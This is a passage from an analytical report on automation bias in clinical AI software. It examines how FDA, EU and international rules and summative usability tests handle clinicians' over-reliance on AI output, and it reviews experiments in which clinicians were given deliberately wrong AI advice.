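The two accounts are compatible because the FDA moved automation bias from the third criterion to the fourth. The passage that JD Supra reports as removed was about whether software "supports or provides recommendations", which is the subject of the third criterion. Others confirm that automation bias reappears under the fourth. National Law Review describes new language there, under which the FDA will consider the urgency of the decision and the level of automation. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* links urgency to the FDA's view that automation bias is more likely when professionals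 have too little time to consider other information. However, Cooley published its analysis on 20 January, so it describes the 6 January version, which the FDA replaced on 29 January.

The move still weakens the role of automation bias in one respect. The FDA now says it will use *enforcement discretion*, meaning it does not intend to apply the device rules, for some programs that give only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate. In 2022, the agency had associated this form of output with automation bias. National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes the whole guidance as a broader reading of the exemption, and says it is unusual for the agency to issue such changes without seeking public comment.

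Software outside the device definition does not have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices before or after sale, as Haynes Boone explains, and those requirements include usability testing. The X-ray company might also sell a program that reads the written records of patients who have recovered from a collapsed lung. It recommends whether to refer each patient for surgery to prevent another collapse, and lists the facts and medical guidelines behind its advice. This program may well fall outside the definition because it does not analyse an image, the decision is not urgent, and the surgeon can check the reasons. A surgeon who accepts a wrong recommendation without checking the reasons makes the same kind of commission error as the doctor who followed the false outline. If the program is outside the definition, the device rules do not require the company to test for this error or to run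 any usability test.

The fourth criterion offers some protection. A program that tells an emergency doctor what to do within minutes is more likely to remain a device, and Covington reports that the FDA wants information for professionals to put decision-relevant details first and avoid overload. But the criterion concerns what the maker intends and what the program enables, and a surgeon who can review the program's reasons may never do so. The FDA uses automation bias here to help decide which software to regulate, which does not require measuring how often professionals over-rely on it.

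### The Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act

The surgery program would probably count as a medical device in the European Union. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation generally places software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body.

Annex I of the Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce, as far as possible, the risks of use error that come from the device's ergonomic features and the environment of use. They must also take account of users' knowledge, experience, training and, where relevant, physical condition. These duties are binding, unlike the FDA's recommendations, but they are general and do not mention automation bias. Because they concern use error, they raise the same dispute as IEC 62366-1 over whether following a wrong output is a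 use error. The Regulation does not prescribe a test for over-reliance.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more explicit. Article 14 requires companies that sell high-risk AI systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. AI medical devices that need a notified body's approval count as high-risk. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables those people to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard the output when necessary, and "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely or over-rely on it automatically, which the Act calls automation bias.

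The provider can build measures into the product where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the hospital to carry out. The X-ray company could hide the outline until the doctor has recorded her own reading. It could also give the hospital a training slide that explains automation bias. Both arguably help doctors remain aware of the bias, but only hiding the outline prevents a doctor from seeing the software's answer before she has read the X-ray herself. Awareness is a weak target, and the Act sets no rate of over-reliance above which a product fails.

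A notified body could read the Act more strictly. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight that aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics defined beforehand. The notified body could therefore ask how the provider knows that its oversight measures work. The provider could still choose a less direct metric, such as the share of doctors who complete the training. Article 14 requires measures against automation bias but does not specify whether the provider must measure their effect.

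These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law, including medical devices. A company that launches its X-ray software in 2027 will have to meet the Medical Device Regulation, but not yet Article 14.

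### International guidance on risk and oversight

ISO (2026) has published TS 24971-2, guidance on applying the risk management standard ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. It helps manufacturers consider risks specific to machine learning but does not oblige them to measure over-reliance. It also excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI. It covers the X-ray software that draws outlines, but would not cover a version that used a language model to write a paragraph about the image. The exclusion is awkward because a fluent paragraph may well persuade a doctor more than an outline does.

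The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which regulators from several countries coordinate their approaches, warns that users may think AI devices reason like humans and over-rely on them as a result. The warning appears in *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, a draft dated 7 April 2026. Its list of risks in human-AI interaction includes automation bias, unjustified dismissal of the device's output, fatigue from constant verification and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge. The forum describes the list as a starting point for risk management and states that the document is neither regulation nor guidance.

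On human oversight, the IMDRF draft recommends designing for users' ability to interpret an output, override it and interrupt the automation. It says that usability testing with representative users can help identify hazards, and refers manufacturers to IEC 62366-1. It also repeats, almost word for word, the phrase in Article 14 of the AI Act about remaining aware of automation bias, but applies it to manufacturers. The Act requires the provider to help doctors notice the tendency in themselves, whereas the draft suggests that human oversight after the product goes on sale can help manufacturers notice it and make adjustments. Manufacturers are better placed to take this responsibility because, unlike doctors, they can change the interface, but the draft proposes no measure they could use to decide when to act.

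The draft also says that risks of this kind may develop over time and may not be detectable in testing or early use. The forum gives no evidence for this, but it is plausible, because a doctor using the software for the first time in a test hasn't seen the months of correct outlines that would make her stop checking. Testing before sale can still catch over-reliance that is present from the first day.

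## What a summative usability test can detect

In the final usability test of the X-ray software, the company watches a small group of doctors use the finished product and records their mistakes. The test can reveal over-reliance only if the software gives a wrong output, at least one doctor follows it, and the tester can tell that the doctor would have done better without it. The company decides whether a wrong output appears. The number of participants and the design of the session both affect whether anyone follows it and whether the tester can interpret what happened.

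### How a company runs the test

Under the FDA's 2016 guidance, participants in a summative usability test have to represent the real users and perform every critical task. The interface has to be the final version, and the test conditions have to be realistic enough for the results to hold in actual use.

For the X-ray software, the company might recruit 15 emergency doctors who do not work for it. It gives them roughly the training a hospital would give, then waits before testing them, because people forget some of what they learn. The FDA accepts a break of an hour in some cases and suggests a day or more in others. Each doctor then works through a list of patients in a mock emergency department, perhaps with dim lighting and a ringing telephone. Doctors can consult the manual if they would have it at work, but nobody tells them to.

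The facilitator mostly keeps quiet. At this stage, the FDA rules out the *think-aloud* technique, in which participants describe their thoughts as they work, because people do not normally use a device that way. The reason is sound, but the rule leaves the tester without a running record of how each doctor reached her diagnosis.

The manufacturer has to define success for each task before the test session. If a doctor copies the software's false outline into the notes, this counts as a failure only if success was defined as reaching the correct diagnosis. Otherwise, the tester has no recorded error to ask the doctor about.

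Testers record use errors, close calls, repeated attempts and signs of confusion. After the doctor finishes all the scenarios, an interviewer asks her open questions, first about what she thought of the device and then about how each error happened. The company then looks for the root cause of each problem and decides whether to change the interface.

Two passages in the guidance support including a wrong output in the test. The FDA's definition of use error excludes only results "caused solely by device failure". The unnecessary chest drain resulted from both the false outline and the doctor's acceptance of it, so it is still a use error. The FDA also asks companies to consider rare scenarios in which a use error could cause serious harm, and a false outline over a fold of skin seems to fit. But a company could reply that reading an outline is an ordinary task, which it has already tested.

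### Where the number 15 comes from

The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and more for some types of device. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use the product. If the X-ray company sold its software to radiologists as well as emergency doctors, it would probably need 30 participants.

IEC 62366-1 gives no usable number, according to Oliver Eidel, who founded the consultancy OpenRegulatory. He refers manufacturers to Annex K of the guidance report IEC TR 62366-2, and his own short answer is a minimum of between five and fifteen. The usual calculation, which the US National Academies present in a set of slides on formative tests, is

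R = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

where P is the probability that a single participant's session shows the problem, n is the number of participants, and R is the probability that at least one session shows it. The term in brackets is the chance that one participant gets through without trouble, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that they all do.

*Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* (2025) quotes an example from the guidance report in which six participants have about an 82 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects a quarter of users. This is the reasoning behind formative tests with five to eight people. For summative tests, the ultrasound study with anaesthesiologists cites the same report for a probability of about 91 per cent with 15 participants. By the formula, that figure corresponds to a problem that affects about 15 per cent of users,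 and rarer problems are easier to miss.

The FDA bases its minimum on a 2003 experiment in which Laura Faulkner had 60 people with varying computer experience use the same program. She then drew samples of different sizes from the results, 100 of each size. Samples of five people found 86 per cent of the known problems on average, but the worst found only 55 per cent. Samples of 15 found 97 per cent on average, and the worst found 90 per cent. Such estimates depend on every participant being equally likely to encounter a given problem and on problems being independent of one another, but the FDA says neither is true in practice.

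Faulkner's percentages are also shares of the problems that her 60 participants ran into, so the total excludes any problem that none of them had the opportunity to meet. If the X-ray software is right about every patient in the test, the chance that a session shows a commission error is zero, and the formula gives zero for any number of participants.

### Published tests of clinical software

Companies don't publish most of their usability records, so published studies show only part of what they test. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 illustrate the range.

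The ultrasound study is the most conventional, though its device uses automated image analysis that is not clearly AI. Fifteen anaesthesiologists from eight institutions had 15 minutes of training, five minutes to try the device and a ten-minute pause. They then worked through nine scenarios containing 49 tasks, from preparing the device to discharging the patient, in a mock operating theatre with a mannequin. They succeeded in 98.2 per cent of the tasks. They gave the device 78.5 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a ten-statement questionnaire on which 68 is the usual threshold for acceptable usability. The investigators also interviewed them about their errors. Some participants had trouble orienting the probe, which the investigators attributed to habits learned on other devices.

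The device displays the artery in green when the probe is well aligned and in red when it is not. One could test for over-reliance by displaying the artery in green when the probe is badly aligned and seeing which users notice. The study design describes no such test.

The overall success rate would not have revealed such a problem anyway. Fifteen people attempting 49 tasks make 735 attempts, of which about 13 failed. If all 15 participants had failed the same task and no others, the overall rate would still have been 98.0 per cent. A reviewer would have to read the full list of errors to notice this.

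In *Usability Validation of an Integrated Hemodynamic and Pulmonary Monitoring System* (2026), the investigators tracked the gaze of medical professionals who had completed training as they used a new monitor for the first time. They examined whether users could operate the monitor safely within a single workflow. They did not assess the accuracy of its readings, and they describe this focus on the interface as consistent with IEC 62366-1. That is a natural reading of the standard, but it leaves out what users do when a reading is wrong.

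The other three tests concern software that informs or advises. *Exploring Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System for Cancer Care* (2025) reports a test under IEC 62366 with six users of the patients' version and six of the professionals' version. The investigators wanted to assess whether the product was clear and easy to use, so they observed the users at work, interviewed them and used the System Usability Scale.

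*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes a formative test of software that summarises medical records. A clinician can click on any sentence in the summary to see the part of the record it came from. This feature is a promising safeguard against over-reliance because it makes checking quick. The test sessions were moderated video calls held between November 2023 and January 2024. A moderated session can show that clinicians are able to use the feature, but not whether they would click on a plausible sentence during a busy shift.

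*Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* (2026) describes a prototype for the staff who run the heart-lung machine during heart surgery. Participants liked the prototype and could generally use it. The paper states that the study did not capture how users respond to incorrect recommendations, how their reliance changes over time, or how they behave when the system is more or less reliable. It concludes that usability evaluations alone are not enough to assess how people and AI work together where safety is critical.

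None of the five research teams set out to measure how users respond to a wrong output. Five studies are too few to show how common such tests are, and two of them concern monitors rather than AI that gives advice. But the five studies are evidence that investigators can follow accepted practice, get good results and publish them without examining over-reliance.

Researchers who want to examine automation bias use a different design from a summative usability test. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) gave clinicians deliberately unsafe recommendations, such as a large increase in a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure was already high, and recorded who rejected the advice or asked a senior colleague for help. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) had physicians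 diagnose simulated patients with or without AI assistance. The researchers expected the AI to improve accuracy but also to lead some physicians to submit its incorrect suggestions as their diagnoses. They describe the study as formative, so a comparison with unaided users is possible while a product is still in development.

A simulation with real AI output doesn't automatically measure over-reliance. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm* (2026), 12 specialists in children's diabetes each led a team through the same simulated emergency with a chatbot built on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. The investigators assessed the teams' performance and gave them a questionnaire on their experience. A chatbot generates a new answer each time, so two teams could get different advice about the same patient. To count cases of over-reliance, someone would have to check every answer and identify the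 wrong ones.

Reader studies can have the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasonography for Gastrointestinal Subepithelial Lesions* (2026) reviews AI that helps doctors interpret ultrasound images of growths beneath the lining of the gut. The review found no study designed to test whether an incorrect AI recommendation could lead a doctor to abandon a correct interpretation. The studies mainly compared accuracy before and after AI assistance.

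### The chance of seeing an error

Suppose the X-ray company chooses ten patients at random for its test and doesn't check whether the software is right about them. If the software errs in 5 per cent of cases, the probability that at least one of the ten outputs is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, so the test will usually include no wrong outputs. Adding participants doesn't change this probability if they all see the same ten patients.

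The company could give each doctor a different set of ten outputs. Fifteen doctors would then see 150 outputs, of which seven or eight would be wrong on average. But if doctors accept 11 per cent of wrong outputs, the chance that at least one doctor will accept a wrong output during the test is only about 56 per cent.

Including more patients would also help, since the chance of at least one wrong output reaches 95 per cent with 59 patients chosen at random. But companies have reasons to shorten their tests. Shin and Lee (2023), in *Optimal Usability Test Procedure Generation for Medical Devices*, propose a method that lists the critical tasks, removes unnecessary steps before and after them, and selects the quickest route that covers them all. For a navigation system used in sinus surgery, this reduced test time by 21 per cent. The method is a sensible way to save money when the aim is to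 see each critical task performed, but it would tend to remove the many ordinary cases in which a wrong output might appear by chance.

Seeding a wrong output is much more efficient because every participant sees it, so the only uncertainty is whether anyone accepts it. The table gives the probability that at least one participant accepts a wrong output when the tester seeds one per person.

| Share of doctors who would accept the wrong output | 15 participants | 30 participants | 60 participants |
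|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 6% | 60% | 84% | 98% |
| 11% | 83% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The rates of 6 and 11 per cent come from an estimate that Strigini and Gadala cite for the share of user decisions affected by automation bias and related problems. They are only illustrative here, because the estimate is not specific to decisions in which the device was wrong. Users could accept a much higher share of wrong outputs, as they do in some experiments. A single seeded wrong output would then almost certainly expose the problem, even with 15 participants.

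A result with no errors is less informative. If none of the 15 doctors accepts the false outline, as many as 18 per cent of doctors could still accept such an outline in practice (the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence bound). If none of 30 doctors accepts it, the bound falls to just under 10 per cent.

These calculations treat any acceptance as over-reliance, although some doctors would have misread the image without the software. Suppose that 5 per cent make the error unaided and 11 per cent make it with the false outline in view. The standard formula for the number of decisions needed in each group is

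n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The constants correspond to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. With rates of 0.11 and 0.05, the result is about 317 decisions in each group.

The 317 decisions also have to be independent, and decisions by the same doctor usually aren't, because a doctor who accepts one false outline is more likely to accept another. If each doctor judged 20 wrong outputs, 16 doctors per group would make 320 decisions, but the company would need more doctors to make up for the lack of independence. Each doctor would also have to read 400 images to see 20 wrong outputs if the software were wrong 5 per cent of the time, as it is in the hospital.

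### The missing comparison group

A usability test normally has no comparison group that works without the device, and for most products it doesn't need one. For example, a nurse can connect a tube to the wrong port of a pump only when using the pump, so there is no rate of that error without the device to compare against.

Doctors can have a high error rate even without diagnostic software. In the invented reader study of the X-ray software, the average doctor working alone missed four of the ten collapsed lungs that the software failed to mark, and with the software she missed eight. If the company showed one such image to 15 doctors in a usability test, about 12 would miss the collapse. The tester might blame the software for all 12 misses, although about six of the doctors would have missed the collapse without it, or he might decide that the image was difficult and blame the software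 for none.

Testing 60 or 100 doctors would estimate more precisely how many miss the collapse with the software, but it would not measure how many miss it unaided. The company also needs unaided readings of the same image, either from other doctors or from the same doctors on another occasion. It may already have suitable readings from a reader study with comparable users and images.

### The first day of use

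Participants in a summative test are usually new to the product. The eye-tracking study of the monitoring system defends this choice on the grounds that hospitals adopt new devices and their staff have to begin using them as newcomers. For ordinary use errors, testing newcomers may even be stricter, since a layout that confuses them at first may stop confusing them after a week.

Strigini and Gadala argue that a test with a single use, often the participant's first, is unlikely to reveal complacency, over-reliance or automation bias, and that some of these effects may appear only after the product goes on sale. A new user can quickly learn what each button does, but may be unable to judge realistically how often a rare failure occurs. Wekenborg and colleagues similarly say that the regulatory frameworks for medical devices, including IEC 62366-1, concentrate on laboratory settings and neglect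 how users learn and adapt over the medium and long term.

In a test of the X-ray software with one planted error among ten patients, a doctor sees at most nine correct outputs before the wrong one. After her first hundred patients at work, she will have seen about 95 correct ones.

Still, a first-use test can catch over-reliance that is present from the start. Strigini and Gadala reason from research on adaptation and cite no experiment that tested the same users on their first day and again months later. Experience can also reduce some errors, for example when a doctor learns that the software often mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs. But users who are accustomed to false prompts in one area of an image may miss a true one there, as Strigini and Gadala note.

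The FDA allows participants to use a device several times in a session if people would use it often and need practice to become proficient. This might give a doctor time to learn the controls, but a single afternoon cannot reproduce the experience of seeing mostly correct outputs for months. Testing more first-time users in the same way does not help, because they also lack that experience.

### Behaviour under observation

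Participants know that someone is watching. The ultrasound study, for example, used a one-way mirror and recorded video and audio. In its advice on formative tests, the FDA warns that participants may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful. A test may underestimate over-reliance if a doctor examines every image to the edges because she knows the company is recording her, but would only glance at the outline at work.

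A summative test could also overestimate automation bias. Participants may trust the product more than they would at work because they assume a company would not show them a faulty one. The FDA gives a hypothetical example in which a user doesn't check a component's expiry date because he doesn't expect the components in a test to be out of date. It classifies this as a "test artifact", meaning an error caused by conditions that differ from actual use, and lists no change to the product.

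That seems reasonable for the expired component, but the same reasoning could excuse over-reliance. A doctor who accepted the false outline might tell the interviewer that she hadn't expected the software to be wrong in a demonstration. The company could then report a test artefact and leave the interface unchanged. But not expecting the software to be wrong is very close to automation bias, and she may not expect it at work either. The FDA offers some protection by saying that many such explanations in one report may mean the company should repeat the test under more realistic conditions.

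### What the interview can and cannot find

Interviews work well when users know why they did something. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a user ignores a warning that a device is overheating. He explains that he did not believe the warning because the device had given repeated false alarms. The FDA suggests reducing the false alarms as one remedy.

Users can report the cause of some over-reliance. For example, a doctor might say she thought the label meant that a radiologist had already confirmed the finding. The company could then reword the label and test again. A summative test with a seeded wrong output is well suited to finding this sort of misunderstanding, which may be common in new AI products.

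But a doctor may understand the label perfectly and still give it too much weight. If asked how she reached her diagnosis, she might say she saw a line on the image that looked like the edge of a collapsed lung. Her answer may be honest, but a doctor who had misread the image unaided would say the same thing. She cannot know what she would have seen without the outline. The FDA acknowledges that users sometimes don't notice their errors, cannot explain them, or give unhelpful explanations.

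The interviewer can ask about an error the doctor did not notice, as long as the tester noticed it. When the software was right, there is no error to ask about, even if the doctor accepted its outline without checking it. Eye-tracking could show that she never looked away from the outlined area, but not whether she would have caught a mistake.

### Causes and rates

Usability specialists can object that much of this arithmetic is irrelevant to the purpose of a summative test. The FDA calls the test primarily qualitative. Its purpose is to find which part of the interface was involved in each error and why, so that the company can improve the design. The FDA says the purpose is not to measure how often an error occurs or to compare the result with a numerical limit. On this view, the company doesn't need 317 decisions per group. If one of 15 doctors accepts a false outline and orders a drain,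 the company already has reason to examine the label, the outline and when they appear.

The objection is right about the purpose of the test, and it shows that a company doesn't need hundreds of participants before it can act. But if no wrong output appears during the test, there is no error to investigate. The objection also assumes that the tester can identify the cause of an error, which is often the hardest part with automation bias.

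The company eventually needs something like a rate. Suppose that three of the 15 doctors accept the false outline. The company changes the software to hide the outline until the doctor has recorded her own reading, then repeats the test with 15 new doctors, and none of them accepts the false outline. The FDA expects such a retest to show that the change reduced the risk. But if the change had no effect, and three of the 30 doctors would have accepted the outline with either version, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that all three were in the first group.

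The FDA's criterion for success also discourages companies from seeding errors. The results should show no use errors that could cause serious harm and could be eliminated or reduced by changing the interface. If errors remain, the company has to show that reducing them further is impossible or impractical and that the benefits outweigh the risk. If 11 per cent of doctors would accept a false outline, a company that seeds one has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one error that it must explain to the agency. A competitor that shows only correct outlines has no such error to explain, even if its software misleads just as many doctors.

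## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Controlled experiments on automation bias can include a comparison with unaided doctors, which a usability test lacks. Researchers choose which cases come with wrong advice, then compare clinicians' answers with the ones they give on the same cases without advice, or at least with correct advice.

### How the experiments work

Suppose researchers have 60 chest X-rays with known diagnoses. They show each image to some doctors with correct advice from the X-ray software, to others with deliberately wrong advice, and to a third group with no advice. Say the doctors get 92 per cent of the images right with correct advice, 80 per cent with no advice and 65 per cent with wrong advice.

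The wrong outputs lowered doctors' accuracy by 15 percentage points, from 80 to 65 per cent, and the correct outputs raised it by 12 points. Together these make a gap of 27 points between correct and wrong advice. Several well-known experiments have no unaided condition and report only this combined gap. If doctors working alone had got 65 per cent right, the gap would still be 27 points, but the wrong advice would have done no harm.

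The researchers assign outputs to images at random because software tends to make mistakes on images that are also difficult for people. Without random assignment, doctors might do worse on the wrongly marked images because those images are harder. An experiment that uses a real product's mistakes can't assign them at random, so it needs unaided readings of the same images for comparison. Randomly assigning doctors to groups also helps prevent the most experienced ones from ending up together.

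The order of the cases matters too. A doctor who sees the software make an obvious mistake on the first image may distrust it for the rest of the session, while one who has just seen 20 correct outputs may have stopped checking. If everyone reads unaided first and with the software later, practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference between the two conditions. The order within each case also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article, reports that physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement.

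Researchers have a practical reason to include many wrong outputs, since at a realistic error rate each doctor would have to read hundreds of images to see enough mistakes. But this makes the experiment less realistic, because the doctor may notice how bad the software is. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) points out that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, which makes users less able to catch its failures. Doctors in an experiment with many errors are therefore probably more suspicious than they would be at work.

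### Physicians with flawed language-model advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual reference sources. Half of the physicians received unmodified recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

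Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unmodified advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) of 8.3 to 19.7. The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with unmodified advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points (10.0 to 26.6).

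These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the flawed advice.

But both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the larger gap, between correct and wrong advice. The benefit of correct advice can be substantial. According to LUMS, the university where Qazi works, his team ran another trial in which 58 physicians with the same amount of training scored 71 per cent with GPT-4o and 43 per cent with conventional online resources, also a difference of 28 points. The two trials used different cases, so one can't subtract one result from the other. But the loss in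 the flawed-advice trial could in principle consist entirely of missing benefit, with the physicians doing no worse than they would have done alone.

Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors degraded performance "by inducing automation bias". Their result shows that 20 hours of training did not enable physicians to make up for wrong advice with their own work. It does not show whether the advice made them perform worse than they would have with no AI advice. A count of how often they gave the planted diagnosis would help to settle this. The trial was also small, with results for 44 of the 50 participants listed in its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*.

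### Wrong predictions and an unaided baseline

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) includes the missing comparison. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each has its own standard treatment, and a patient can have more than one at once. The researchers wrote up the cases of 45 real patients and gave each clinician nine of them in an online survey.

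Clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI model's score from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes. The remaining 134 saw the same scores, except that where the model was likely to mislead, a message said it deferred to them. Researchers call withholding predictions in this way *selective prediction*. The errors were the model's own. Of its 135 predictions for the 45 patients, the researchers identified 28 that were nearly all wrong and analysed clinicians' decisions about them.

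| Decisions where the AI was wrong | Clinician alone | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Treated without needing it | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |
| Needed treatment but not given it | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |

The 12-point fall in correct decisions, from 62 to 50 per cent, estimates harm in the strict sense because it is measured against clinicians working alone on the same conditions. The confidence intervals in brackets are wide, but they include large differences between patients and diagnoses, which the statistical model accounts for when it compares the columns. The fall was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

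The unaided cases always came first, so the order could have affected the results. The group with withheld predictions provides a partial check. Those clinicians were just as far into the survey but gave unneeded treatment at almost exactly the baseline rate, so tiredness does not explain why the other group gave more of it. An effect of order can't be excluded for undertreatment, which rose by about ten points whether clinicians saw a wrong prediction or none. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease, even though the researchers had made them confirm that it did not mean this.

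The hidden predictions are also relevant to the common assumption in AI research that clinicians behave as if they had no software when their software abstains. If the X-ray software simply left uncertain images unmarked, some doctors would presumably take the missing mark as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Pathologists who changed correct answers

A third design compares each clinician's judgements with and without AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Participants judged 20 images without AI and, at least two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI estimate. They had a ten-second countdown on half the images in each round. The researchers used a working AI model so that participants would see realistic mistakes. About half of its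 estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors.

On average, the AI made participants' estimates more accurate. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked at a threshold that matters for treatment. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a misleading test result. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, a participant changed their estimate to the AI's side of the threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments and made a correct answer wrong in the other 38, or about 7 per cent of all the assessments. Changes towards the AI therefore introduced more errors than they corrected at the threshold, even though participants' average error fell.

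Some of the 38 reversals might have happened without the AI. Pathologists vary a good deal on this task, which is partly why Rosbach and colleagues chose it, and one who estimates 27 per cent one day may estimate 23 per cent two weeks later with no advice. The study had no control group that judged the images twice without AI, so it can't show how often this happens. The 7 per cent is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the reversals that the AI caused in this sample.

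*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would correct an AI when they could see evidence against it. The AI sorted patients into two groups, and the physicians could observe how well a treatment worked in each. In the first experiment the treatment worked moderately and equally well in both groups, and in the second it worked in neither, so the AI's classification was wrong both times. In both experiments the physicians trusted the classification and did not use the results to override it. In the second experiment, they also did not realise that the treatment was useless.

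### Earlier experiments

The most often quoted figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed a new AI product had produced these suggestions, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

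Very experienced readers gave the correct rating for 82.3 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent, and inexperienced readers from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. These differences are large, but they again compare correct advice with wrong advice. A wrong rating does not necessarily mean a missed cancer, because neighbouring categories on the scale can lead to the same follow-up. The study divided only 27 radiologists among three levels of experience, so the figures for each level depend on few people.

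Jabbour's group had already tested clinicians with a systematically biased AI model in a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by about nine points even when each came with an explanation. A standard model with explanations raised accuracy by over four points compared with the baseline.

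*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Accuracy was significantly worse when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. Clinicians may therefore follow wrong advice from an AI for much the same reasons that they follow it from a colleague. This makes little difference to a manufacturer, since the patient gets the same unnecessary treatment, such as a chest drain, in both cases. But it suggests that a warning about computers addresses only part of the cause.

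The problem predates modern AI. From the 1990s, companies sold computer-aided detection programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms with prompts. The same 2026 paper cites an experiment in which wrong prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided. Andrey Povyakalo and colleagues later reanalysed data on such a program. They found that it helped weaker readers with the easier cancers but hindered the best readers with difficult ones, a difference that an average over all readers would have hidden.

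| Experiment | Clinicians | How much advice was wrong | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 | 3 of 6 cases | Correct advice | Score of 73.3% against 84.9% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 259 | 28 of 135 predictions | No advice | 50% against 62% correct on those predictions |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 | About half with substantial errors | Own unaided estimate | 38 of 560 assessments changed from right to wrong |
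| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40 suggestions | Correct advice | 20–46% correct against 80–82% |

### The figure of 6 to 11 per cent

Rosbach and colleagues attribute the range of 6 to 11 per cent, which Strigini and Gadala also cite, to *Automation bias*, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011). They say the range refers to "negative consultations", in which a clinician reaches a correct answer, consults the software, and then changes to a wrong one. They name five studies in the review that measured this, published between 1999 and 2006.

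All five studies are therefore about software from before modern AI, and mostly about tasks without images. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes a result similar to the lower end of the range, in which clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for a computerised diagnostic system's wrong advice in 6 per cent of cases. That result may come from one of the five studies.

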